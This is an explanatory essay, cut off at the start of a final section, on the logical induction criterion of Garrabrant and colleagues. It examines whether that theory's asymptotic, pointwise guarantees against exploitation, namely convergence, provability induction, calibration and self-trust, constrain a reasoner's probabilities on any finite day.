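# Does logical induction's guarantee against exploitation in the limit guide agents with limited time?

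## Probabilities for unproved statements and the logical induction criterion

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Logical Induction* (2016). In the theory, a reasoner must buy and sell bets on mathematical statements every day, using its probabilities as prices. The single requirement is that no betting strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast, and that risks only a limited sum, may win an unlimited amount from the reasoner over infinite time.

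Many attractive properties follow from this requirement, and an algorithm provably meets it. But the requirement concerns an infinite sequence of days, and every actual reasoner stops after finitely many. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on a conjecture acts on the probability she has today. Whether the requirement offers her any guidance depends on exactly what it rules out, which the definitions specify.

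### Uncertainty that thinking alone could remove

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that computation or proof alone could in principle settle. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from empirical uncertainty with the example of an observer who knows exactly which program a computer is running but is unsure of the output. If the output depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, because thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell. It is logical if the program has no hidden input and computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, and the observer has not done the calculation.

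Mathematicians routinely handle uncertainty about unproved statements without a theory. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that may or may not be prime. Nothing about N is random, but before anyone has tried any divisions, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1 in ln N (the natural logarithm of N), because that is roughly how common primes are among numbers of that size.

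Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such a judgement. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ (a letter that will stand for any sentence under discussion) be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from basic arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain of φ, even if nobody has computed the digit. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. The sensible answer of one in ten breaks the law either way. Yuan argues more generally that the axioms give equivalent statements equal probability and every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must therefore be logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every consequence of what it knows. The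 statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950.

An obvious repair is to impose the law only from the day somebody proves that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something of this kind in 1967. This is sensible, but it leaves open what the probability should be before the proof, so 1 per cent and 99 per cent are equally acceptable the day before. A reasoner also cannot simply calculate the ideal probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that various natural proposals for probabilities over arithmetical sentences lead to values that cannot be defined in arithmetic, and so cannot be computed. The most natural weakening they found makes the values definable but still not computable. A usable theory therefore has to cover the probabilities of a reasoner who is still finding things out.

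### The parts of the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues model that reasoner as one side of a stock market in mathematical claims. Proved sentences arrive from outside through a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that releases a finite list of them each day and never withdraws one. The list for day n, written Dₙ, therefore contains all the earlier lists. Their standard example of Dₙ is the list of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. This process is slow, since a theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long doesn't appear until day one million.

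A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one a day. The day-n list, Pₙ, gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner will buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75 per cent. The reasoner lists prices daily because the theory separates what it already believes from what it could work out with more time, just as most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even but have to count the ones in a longer sum. This definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so the same list can price a sentence and its negation at 70 cents each.

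The constraint on prices comes from *traders*, which are betting strategies. A trader has a rule for each day that sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The cost of the order counts as part of the trade, so a trader that buys one share of φ at 40 cents holds a share and a debt of 40 cents. A trader needs no mathematical knowledge. For example, one simple strategy buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sells the other, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If the prices differ by 10 cents, it trades a tenth of a share each way and gains one cent, whatever φ is about and whether or not φ is true.

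The criterion applies only to *efficiently computable* traders, those for which some program produces the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. Running times that grow like n² or n¹⁰ qualify, but 2ⁿ does not. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for its mathematical convenience and remark that a stricter one would give "dumber" reasoners that run faster. The limit restricts only how running time grows with n. The polynomial may have any constant factor, and the program may contain any finite table of facts, so the limit excludes no trade on any given day. Some of the proofs in the 2016 paper rely on this freedom by using a trader with a built-in starting date that nobody needs to know how to find.

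Before anyone knows which sentences are true, the theory values a trader's shares in every *plausible world*. A world plausible on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything on the list Dₙ. Such a world can be mathematically impossible. For example, until the deductive process releases sentences that rule it out, the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and a 4 in some plausible worlds. The definition is this loose so that a reasoner can check plausibility for any finite set of sentences by a finite computation, which is impossible in general for consistency with arithmetic.

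*Exploitation* puts these pieces together. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be a trader's trades. Take the total of its trades up to day n, value that total in each world W plausible on day n, and do the same for every n. The result is the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's risk is limited but its possible winnings are not. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing an algorithm that they call LIA.

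The winnings in this definition may never be paid out. Suppose that the deductive process never settles a sentence and that the reasoner lets its price sink towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on, and never spend more than a dollar. Worlds in which the sentence is true remain plausible forever, and the trader exploits the market because its worth in those worlds grows without limit. The winnings measure how badly the prices fit the possibilities that remain open.

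### Why traders may not react abruptly

The number of shares that a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, traders could exploit sentences that refer to their own prices. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A share of χ is worth a dollar if the reasoner sets its price below 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents at any price. It can do this every day with a new sentence about that day's price, so no market could meet the criterion if such traders were allowed.

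That strategy is not allowed because it is not continuous. The closest permitted version buys a full share at 49 cents or less, sells a full share at 51 cents or more, and slides evenly from buying to selling in between. It makes no trade at exactly 50 cents, so the reasoner can quote that price and lose nothing. A trader redesigned to sell a little at 50 cents would make no trade at some slightly lower price, and the reasoner could quote that price instead. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another always makes no trade at some price in between.

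Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the condition as finite precision, meaning that the trader can see prices but can't react to very small shifts in them. They argue that something like it is strictly necessary for the market to have accurate beliefs about its own prices. The condition limits traders only slightly. For example, a strategy meant to buy only below 50 cents can buy a full share at prices up to 49 cents, then taper to nothing at 50, so it buys less than it otherwise would only when the price is barely below its limit.

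### One trade, valued day by day

Suppose φ is a theorem whose proof the deductive process releases on day 30, and nothing released earlier settles it. On day 10 the reasoner prices φ at 40 cents, and a trader buys one share. The trader's net worth is then as follows.

| | Plausible worlds where φ is true | Plausible worlds where φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Days 10 to 29 | gain of 60 cents | loss of 40 cents |
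| Day 30 onwards | gain of 60 cents | no such worlds remain |

The proof rules out the worlds in which the share was worthless, without changing the share's value in any world. From then on, the trader is 60 cents ahead in every remaining world. The reasoner has made a mistake and lost money, but this is not exploitation, because the trader's worth never rises above 60 cents.

Suppose instead that the price stays at 40 cents and the trader buys a share every day from day 10. By the end of day 29 it has bought 20 shares for 8 dollars, which is the most it can lose. From day 30 each share adds a guaranteed 60 cents. After 1,667 purchases the trader is 1,000 dollars ahead.

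Everything now depends on what comes later. If the reasoner raises the price to a dollar at this point, the winnings stop at 1,000 dollars, the set of values has a ceiling, and the criterion permits the whole episode. If the price stays at 40 cents for ever and the trader goes on buying, there is no ceiling and the market fails. (It would not save the market if this particular trader lost interest at 1,000 dollars while the price stayed put. Another efficiently computable trader could carry on, and the criterion covers them all.)

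A finite gain does not count as exploitation, however large it is. A trader that buys a billion shares on day 10 and then stops trading can win 600 million dollars without violating the criterion. A second trader finds a proved sentence underpriced by one cent on day 1, day 10, day 100, and every later power of ten, and buys one share each time. It has won only $1.01 by day 10¹⁰⁰, but its winnings eventually pass every bound, so it exploits the market. A reasoner who stops on day 10¹⁰⁰ has lost 600 million dollars to the first trader, which the criterion permits, and about a dollar to the second, which it forbids.

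### What the theory claims for itself

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts under deductive limits. Their first reason is that it weakens a requirement from an old argument for ordinary probability theory, that a rational reasoner never accepts a Dutch book (a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens). Their second is that a surprising number of good properties follow from the criterion alone.

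The paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and has "abysmal runtime". Its good properties hold only in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long they take to emerge. The paper often uses the phrase "in a timely manner", which means that for any margin of error there is some day after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin of the right value. That day can be arbitrarily late. The paper compares the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method from the 1960s for predicting observations. No computer can run that method, but its central idea of weighing many predictors against one another is now common in statistics and machine learning.

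In the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues also gathered 17 desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty, most of them from earlier literature, and checked their algorithm against each.

| | Desideratum | What it asks of the reasoner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A computer can carry out the method | Met |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | After infinite thought, beliefs obey logic and probability theory | Met |
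| 3 | Approximate coherence | Beliefs roughly obey them along the way | Met |
| 4 | Statistical patterns | With nothing better to go on, probabilities match how often similar claims are true | Met |
| 5 | Calibration | Of the claims given 80 per cent, about 80 per cent are true | Met |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without proof | Met |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list keeps some probability | Met |
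| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predictions rival those of Solomonoff's ideal | Met |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly follow Bayes' theorem | Met |
| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes | Met |
| 11 | Self-trust | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Met |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Met |
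| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a universal claim approaches certainty as the examples seen approach all examples | Not met |
| 14 | Efficiency | The method runs fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | It can aim at the claims that matter for a decision and spend no more thought than needed | Not met |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | It gives reasonable answers about what would follow if a false theorem were true | Unclear |
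| 17 | Old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts already known | Unclear |

Only numbers 1 and 12 went into the design, and numbers 2 to 11 follow from them, which is a strong result. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version, lists only the twelve that the theory satisfies.

No method can satisfy numbers 1, 2 and 13 together, so LIA, which is computable and coherent in the limit, cannot also be Gaifman inductive. Garrabrant and colleagues report no such impossibility for efficiency or decision rationality, the two properties that a reasoner with a deadline needs most. LIA fails those two because it is purely a learner, with no way to choose what to reason about or to economise on reasoning.

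The claim that the algorithm meets its desiderata also deserves some caution. The case for approximate coherence is explicitly about finite times. Suppose that a slow program is run on the input 7. A reasoner could give 100 per cent both to the claim that it outputs 0 and to the claim that it outputs 1, then correct itself when the program finishes. It would still be coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues rightly think that this is not good enough. But their theorems are asymptotic too. They rule out making the mistake for ever along an endless, easily generated series of such pairs, but the reasoner can still make it on the pair it is currently considering. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that there is "ample room to disagree" about desiderata that the algorithm meets only asymptotically.

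David Corfield, who has written on probability in mathematics, made a related complaint in the discussion below Yuan's article. He wrote that the theory offers very little on decision rationality, although what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture is surely one of the most interesting things about the subject. He had in mind analogies between fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that a logical inductor does learn an analogy if it can be written as two efficiently computable sequences of statements that are usually true or false together. This guarantee is also asymptotic, but Corfield's mathematician has only one conjecture to judge, not an endless sequence of similar ones.

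There is still interest in applying the theory to agents with limited resources. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as a precise way for a computationally bounded agent to update its confidence while proofs are still coming in. Its example is the claim that another agent will cooperate, in a setting where simpler agents search for a proof within a fixed budget. An agent in that position has to stop thinking on some day N and act. Two questions are then what the criterion implies about the agent's probabilities on day N, and whether it constrains how the agent uses them.

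## What the criterion guarantees, and how the guarantees are dated

Garrabrant and colleagues derive nearly fifty theorems from the logical induction criterion, which excludes only one kind of loss. The theorems hold for every logical inductor, not only LIA, if the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent and the process eventually rules out every world that contradicts them.

The prices form a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Some theorems concern a single row, and describe where the price of one fixed sentence ends up as the days pass. Others concern a diagonal, and describe the price of φₙ on day n for a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, and so on. Both kinds are guarantees about the limit as the number of days goes to infinity, and neither gives a date by which its result holds. But the diagonal theorems come much closer to what a reasoner with a deadline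 needs.

### One sentence as the days pass

The most basic row theorem is convergence. For every sentence φ, the price settles down to a limit:

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞.

For every sentence φ and every margin ε > 0, there is a day N after which the price of φ is always within ε of P∞(φ). N can depend on both the sentence and the margin.

The proof constructs a trader that buys low and sells high. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, the trader could gain at least 20 cents per share on each swing. A trader that bought 10 shares the first time the price fell, 100 the next time, and then 1,000 would profit on every round, but it would not count as exploiting the market because its possible losses would have no limit. The trader in the paper avoids this by never holding more than one share.

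The second row theorem is coherence in the limit, which is that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. By a result of Haim Gaifman from 1964, it is enough to check three conditions:

- If the axioms prove φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms refute φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

If one of these failed, a trader could wait until the relevant proof had appeared and the prices had almost settled, and profit from the discrepancy every day after that.

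For sentences that the axioms settle, this guarantee is weak. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could meet it by pricing every sentence at zero and raising the price to a dollar when a proof arrives. That reasoner would become certain of every theorem without anticipating any of them, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who has to act before the proof arrives.

Row theorems have more content for sentences that the axioms never settle. *Non-dogmatism* is the property that P∞(φ) > 0 unless the axioms refute φ, and P∞(φ) < 1 unless they prove it. The proof uses the trader from the previous section that keeps buying as the price sinks towards zero. The *Occam bounds* add a floor that depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that for every sentence φ that the axioms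 do not refute,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

and for every φ that they do not prove, P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

The quantifiers are in a better order here because a single C works for all sentences. A sentence that a 20-bit program can print has a limiting probability of at least about a millionth of C, and each additional bit halves this lower bound. But the theorem doesn't give a value for C, and no program can compute κ in general. The bound also applies only to the limiting price, so a logical inductor may price an open question at zero today.

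A related theorem covers whole theories. For any list of sentences φₙ that a computer can enumerate and that is consistent with the axioms, there is an ε > 0 such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. The usual axioms of set theory form an infinite list, and taking φₙ to be the first n of them joined by "and" shows that the whole theory keeps some probability in the limit. A reasoner who gave each axiom an independent 50 per cent would give probability zero to their all being true. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this open-mindedness is useful because a reasoner can later adopt a new assumption by conditioning on it, which causes trouble if the assumption already has probability zero.

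### The nth sentence on day n

To illustrate the diagonal theorems, suppose a program takes a whole number n and always outputs a digit from 0 to 9, although the axioms can't prove this for all n at once. Its running time grows so fast that the deductive process releases the result of run n, the run on input n, only on day 2ⁿ. This adapts an example in the 2016 paper, in which the outputs are 0, 1 or 2. Let φₙ be the sentence "run n outputs a digit from 0 to 9". Each φₙ is a theorem, because carrying out run n proves it. The sequence is efficiently computable, because writing φₙ down takes little time however long the run takes.

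The theorem for such cases is *provability induction*. If φ₁, φ₂, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For every such sequence and every ε > 0, there is a day N such that Pₙ(φₙ) > 1 − ε for every n > N. Likewise, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0 in any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms refute. Garrabrant and colleagues call this outpacing deduction. From some day on, the reasoner is nearly certain on day n that run n will output a digit, 2ⁿ − n days before the deductive process proves it. They compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, begins to trust the new ones even when the proofs are far beyond him.

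The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that for some ε the price of φₙ on day n is below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. Consider a trader, which might be called the patient buyer, that follows these rules:

1. On day n it looks only at φₙ. It buys if the price is below 1 − ε, buys proportionally less as the price rises from there to 1 − ε/2, and buys nothing above that, which keeps the strategy continuous.
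2. It never holds more than one share in total of sentences that it has not yet seen confirmed.
3. To find out which of its sentences the deductive process has confirmed, it runs a check each day but gives up after n steps, so it may notice a proof late.

The patient buyer is efficiently computable, since it only has to write down φₙ and run a check with a time limit. Its risk is limited, because the unconfirmed shares never amount to more than one and so can never lose it more than a dollar. And its winnings have no limit. Every φₙ is a theorem, so the process confirms each purchase sooner or later, the trader notices, and it is free to buy again. By assumption another low price always comes along. Each share costs at most 1 − ε/2 and turns out to be worth a dollar, so after buying S shares in all the trader's worth is at least

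−1 + (ε/2) · S

in every plausible world, and S grows without limit. The patient buyer therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion. So for each ε, the price of φₙ on day n can be below 1 − ε only finitely often.

This argument shows that the mistakes end, but not when. Suppose the reasoner prices every φₙ at 80 cents and the patient buyer makes its first purchase on day 10. The result of run 10 arrives on day 1,024, so the trader can't buy again before then. The result of that second purchase arrives no earlier than day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Until then the trader has bought two shares and made one confirmed gain of 20 cents, while the reasoner has repeated its mistake every day. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders for ease of proof and that a cleverer one would profit faster, but the criterion still permits a trader any finite gain.

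### Why the diagonal matters more

A reasoner that prices everything at zero until a proof arrives satisfies the row condition for theorems but fails provability induction, because for every n it still prices φₙ at zero on day n. A diagonal theorem therefore requires a reasoner to anticipate what it hasn't yet proved. Such a theorem also matches the position of someone with a deadline, who faces a question on day n that she can't answer in time and has to use whatever probability she has.

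The guarantee doesn't require pairing the nth sentence with the nth day. If a program can write down φₙ efficiently, it can also write down the sentence numbered n², so the reasoner learns to be confident by day n about run n². The same holds for any polynomial. The reasoner also doesn't keep learning and forgetting such things. If the limiting prices P∞(φₙ) approach an efficiently computable sequence of values pₙ, then the largest gap between pₙ and the price of φₙ on day n or any later day tends to zero.

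A further theorem, *preemptive learning*, covers patterns of prices that no efficient program can generate. For each n, take the highest price that φₙ ever reaches on or after day n. The theorem is that

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (sup of Pₘ(φₙ) over all m ≥ n),

where "lim inf" is the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to, and "sup" is the least upper bound. So if the reasoner always ends up raising φₙ to 90 cents or more at some time, then for large n it has already raised it to about 90 cents by day n. Slow deduction does not hold back a pattern that the reasoner is ever going to recognize.

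Diagonal theorems also cover relations between sentences. In the digit program, exactly one of the ten claims from "run n outputs 0" to "run n outputs 9" must be true. The sum of their prices on day n therefore tends to 1 as n grows, even while the reasoner has no idea which digit will come up.

### Frequencies and calibration

What the ten prices should be individually depends on whether the outputs follow a pattern. Suppose that they don't, as far as any efficient method can tell. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the proportion of true ones tends to p, not only in the whole sequence but in every infinite part of it that an efficient program could single out using the market's prices. (The program may also give sentences fractional weights.) For an efficiently computable sequence of this kind, in which the axioms settle every sentence,

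Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞.

If each digit appears pseudorandomly with frequency one in ten, the price of "run n outputs 7" on day n tends to 10 cents. The proof uses the patient buyer again, with the frequency p in place of 1. The paper treats provability induction as the special case p = 1.

The best-known illustration is that, for large n, a logical inductor on day n gives about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of pi is a 7". This depends on the digit being hard to compute by day n. Known methods calculate the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so if the claim is literally about the nth digit, an efficient trader can know the answer, and the price must approach 0 or 1 according to the truth. The formal version in the paper therefore uses the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already too large to write out. The theorem then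 gives 10 per cent on the unproved assumption that those digits have no efficiently detectable pattern. Under that assumption, the price of the nth sentence on day n stays near 0.1 for large n, even though the price of each individual sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1 because the axioms settle every digit of pi.

The calibration theorems apply without any assumption of randomness, but they are weaker. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms settle, and let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Choose weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, that an efficient program can compute continuously from the prices. The average bias up to day n is

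[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The theorem is that this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to 0. Weights that pick out the days when the price is near 80 cents give ordinary calibration. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. The theorem also allows other weights, which makes it stronger than calibration. A reasoner could fake calibration by giving 80 per cent to claims it was sure of, to raise the proportion of true claims at that price.

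Good calibration "infinitely often" still permits very long stretches of bad calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. An unpredictable digit of pi determines whether the sentences in each block are all true or all false, so the sensible price is always 50 cents. If the block of a billion comes out true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true when it ends. If the next block comes out false, that figure falls to 10 per cent or less ten billion days later. A reasoner that priced every sentence at 50 cents would look badly calibrated at both points, though it had made no mistake.

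The average bias does tend to 0 if the weights pick out sentences far enough apart for an efficient program to determine whether each one is true before the next comes up. In the digit program, this means waiting for the result of one selected run before selecting another. If the first selected run is run 1, the next four can be no earlier than runs 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the number of the one after that has almost 20,000 digits. A reasoner with a deadline would therefore never accumulate the kind of record to which this stronger guarantee applies.

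### Trusting later beliefs

A reasoner who could stop today or think for longer would like to know how today's probability relates to tomorrow's. The self-trust theorems address this. Let f(n) be a later day, where the function f is not too hard to compute, and let Eₙ stand for the average value that the reasoner expects on day n. Then for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the difference between

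Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n))

tends to 0. If the reasoner prices "run n outputs 7" at 10 cents on day n, then for large n the price it expects to give on day 2ⁿ, when the result is in, also averages about 10 cents. The reasoner does not expect further thought to move its probability in any particular direction. This fixes only the average, however. The later price will be near 0 or near a dollar, so waiting may be worth a great deal to somebody who has to bet on the result.

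The theorem that the paper actually calls *self-trust* is, roughly,

Eₙ(φₙ, given that the price of φₙ on day f(n) will exceed p) ≥ p,

with an error that vanishes as n grows. Asked how likely a claim is if it will later come to believe it with more than 95 per cent confidence, the reasoner answers at least 95 per cent. The exact version replaces "will exceed p" with a quantity that slides continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. A sharp cutoff would make the theorem false because of sentences like "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". On learning that its later price will be 50 cents or more, the reasoner should give that sentence probability 0.

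These are also diagonal theorems, so they don't settle individual cases. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) write that "it's hard to say" whether a logical inductor knows its own price for a particular sentence on a particular day, because that depends on whether it has learned the relevant pattern yet.

### What follows about run 1,000

If somebody asks the reasoner on day 1,000 whether run 1,000 of the program will output a digit from 0 to 9, the theorems don't constrain its answer. Even a price of 2 cents is consistent with all of them, because provability induction allows finitely many exceptions for each ε, and run 1,000 may be one of those exceptions.

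No finite record of successes shows that day N has passed. If the reasoner has priced the claim above 99 cents for every run from 1 to 999, that may be good ordinary evidence about run 1,000, but the theorem adds nothing to it. Day N can be arbitrarily late even in what the paper calls learning "in a timely manner", and no computable rule gives a safe waiting time for every theorem. The row theorems do apply to run 1,000, and they imply that the price of that one claim must eventually approach a dollar. But the deductive process settles the claim only on day 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and even then they set no date by which the price must follow.

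Garrabrant and colleagues partly answer the worry about single sentences by pointing out that each sentence belongs to many sequences. The claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32, for example, belongs to the sequence of claims that it outputs 17 on input n, the sequence of claims that it outputs n on input 32, and others. What the reasoner learns about each sequence constrains the price of that claim, and they write that sensible beliefs will "hopefully" emerge before the reasoner could simply run the program. Their caution is justified, because convergence on the diagonal is *pointwise*, meaning that each sequence has its own day N. Placing run 1,000 in a thousand different sequences produces a thousand such days, and the theorems do not guarantee that any of them comes before day 1,000. A *uniform* guarantee, with one day that served for every sequence, would establish when the reasoner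 becomes competent, but none of these theorems is uniform.

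## What the criterion leaves open on any given day

A logical inductor can misprice any sentence on any day, just as it can misprice run 1,000 on day 1,000. Whether a market meets the logical induction criterion depends only on its prices over the infinitely many days still to come, so the criterion alone does not constrain today's prices, or those of the first billion days.

### Rewriting the first 10¹⁰⁰ days

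Garrabrant and colleagues prove a precise version of this, which they call *closure under finite perturbations*. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is.

To see why, suppose that markets A and B agree on every day after day N, and that an efficiently computable trader exploits A. A second trader can then exploit B as follows:

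1. Up to day N it makes no trades.
2. After day N it places the orders that the first trader would place in market A. Those orders may depend on A's early prices, which B never had, so the second trader carries a table of them in its program. (The table is finite if each early list prices only finitely many sentences above zero, as LIA's lists do.)
3. The two markets now have the same prices, so the same orders cost the same in both.

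The second trader's worth differs from the first trader's only by the value of the first trader's trades up to day N. Those trades involved a finite number of shares, so in every world their value lies between −c and c dollars for some fixed c. The second trader's possible winnings are therefore still unlimited and its possible losses still limited, so it exploits B. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

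A market could price "0 = 1" at a dollar and every other sentence at zero through day 10¹⁰⁰, then switch to LIA's prices. The deductive process refutes "0 = 1" early on, and after that a trader who sells one share a day collects a dollar each time and never pays anything back. By day 10¹⁰⁰ the trader has won nearly 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. The market is still a logical inductor, because the trader's winnings level off once LIA's prices take over, so all the theorems about convergence, outpacing deduction, calibration and self-trust hold for it.

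The theorem also works in the other direction. A market that follows LIA until day 10¹⁰⁰ and then prices every sentence at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor, but someone who stops before then would see only LIA's prices. For that person, meeting the criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to have good prices. Nobody would build either market, and LIA produces definite prices each day. But any confidence in its early prices has to come from how LIA works, because a market with absurd early prices can also satisfy the criterion.

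### No program can compute the waiting time

A reasoner might accept late guarantees if she could find out how late they were. She would need a program that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day after which the price of φ stays within ε of its limit. Alex Mennen argued in the forum thread *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* that no such program can exist.

A timer would let us build a second program, the sorter, which separates provable sentences from refutable ones. Given φ, the sorter runs the timer with a margin of 25 cents and computes the price of φ on a day late enough to meet that margin. It answers "yes" if the price is above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. If the axioms prove φ, the limit is a dollar, so the price on that day is at least 75 cents and the answer is "yes". If the axioms refute φ, the price is at most 25 cents and the answer is "no". If they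 do neither, the sorter may give either answer, but it always gives one.

No program can do what the sorter does. To show this, write a program q that works as follows:

- It forms the sentence "q outputs 0". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.)
- It runs the sorter on that sentence.
- If the answer is "yes", it outputs 1. If the answer is "no", it outputs 0.

The sorter always answers, so q always finishes, and the axioms can prove the result of any finished computation step by step. If the sorter answers "yes", q outputs 1, and the axioms refute a sentence the sorter accepted. If it answers "no", q outputs 0, and the axioms prove a sentence it rejected. The sorter is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist, and neither can the timer.

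The diagonal theorems have the same problem. A sequence can repeat one sentence forever, so a program that computed waiting times for diagonals would also compute them for single sentences.

This argument is sound, but it isn't a reason to prefer another method. It uses only two facts about logical inductors: a program can compute their prices, and those prices approach a dollar for theorems and zero for refutable sentences. Any method with both properties has the same limitation, even one that prices every sentence at zero until it finds a proof or refutation. The argument also rules out only a program that can calculate, for every sentence, a day after which the price will stay close to its limit. Someone might still prove that such a program exists for a narrower family of sentences, such as claims about programs with known running times.

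### Why one day cannot serve for every pattern

The same reasoning applies to the prices on a single day. For any day n, a program can test whether a sentence's price that day is above 50 cents, so this test can't separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Therefore, on every day, a logical inductor prices some theorem at 50 cents or less, or some refutable sentence above 50 cents, although it eventually corrects each such error.

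This rules out a uniform version of provability induction. Suppose the badly priced sentence on day n is a theorem. Consider the sequence with that theorem in the nth position and "1 + 1 = 2" in every other. A short program can generate this sequence, and all its members are theorems, so the price of the kth sentence on day k tends to a dollar. But the reasoner still prices the nth sentence badly on day n. (If the badly priced sentence is refutable, the same argument works with a sequence of refutable sentences.) Since such a sequence exists for every n, there is no single day after which the reasoner prices all of these sequences accurately.

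Another participant in the forum thread made the point in terms of money. A uniform guarantee might require that, for every ε, there is a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1 + ε. Three successive runs of the digit program have a thousand possible combinations of outputs. If the outputs have no pattern that an efficient trader could detect, then on a late enough day the correct combination costs about a tenth of a cent. A trader with that combination written into its program can buy it and receive a dollar when the results arrive, multiplying its money by a thousand. With six runs the factor is a million. The criterion allows traders to contain any finite table of facts, so there is a trader like this for every day, however late.

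It would be unreasonable to blame a reasoner for losing to someone who was given the answers, so the participant advised against treating every profitable trader as evidence of a mistake. The participant also pointed out that a single efficient trader can check a growing set of sentences for coherence, search for proofs by several strategies and look for many statistical patterns at once. A market that no longer loses to that trader has therefore got all of these roughly right. Similarly, any finite collection of sequences has one day that works for all of them, the latest of their separate days. A mathematician who listed a thousand patterns in advance would have a single date for the whole list, but no general way to work out that date.

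Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a paper generalizing the theory to forecasting, replied in the thread that convergence can't be uniform and shouldn't be. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until very late, nothing can distinguish them before then. The same applies to human brains and to ordinary Bayesian inference, where the speed of learning depends on the prior probability of the correct hypothesis. She is right that pointwise convergence isn't unique to logical induction. But a Bayesian can write down a prior and see which hypotheses will take longer to learn. The logical induction criterion includes nothing that serves as a prior, so it doesn't indicate which patterns a logical inductor will learn first.

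### Freedom that remains in the limit

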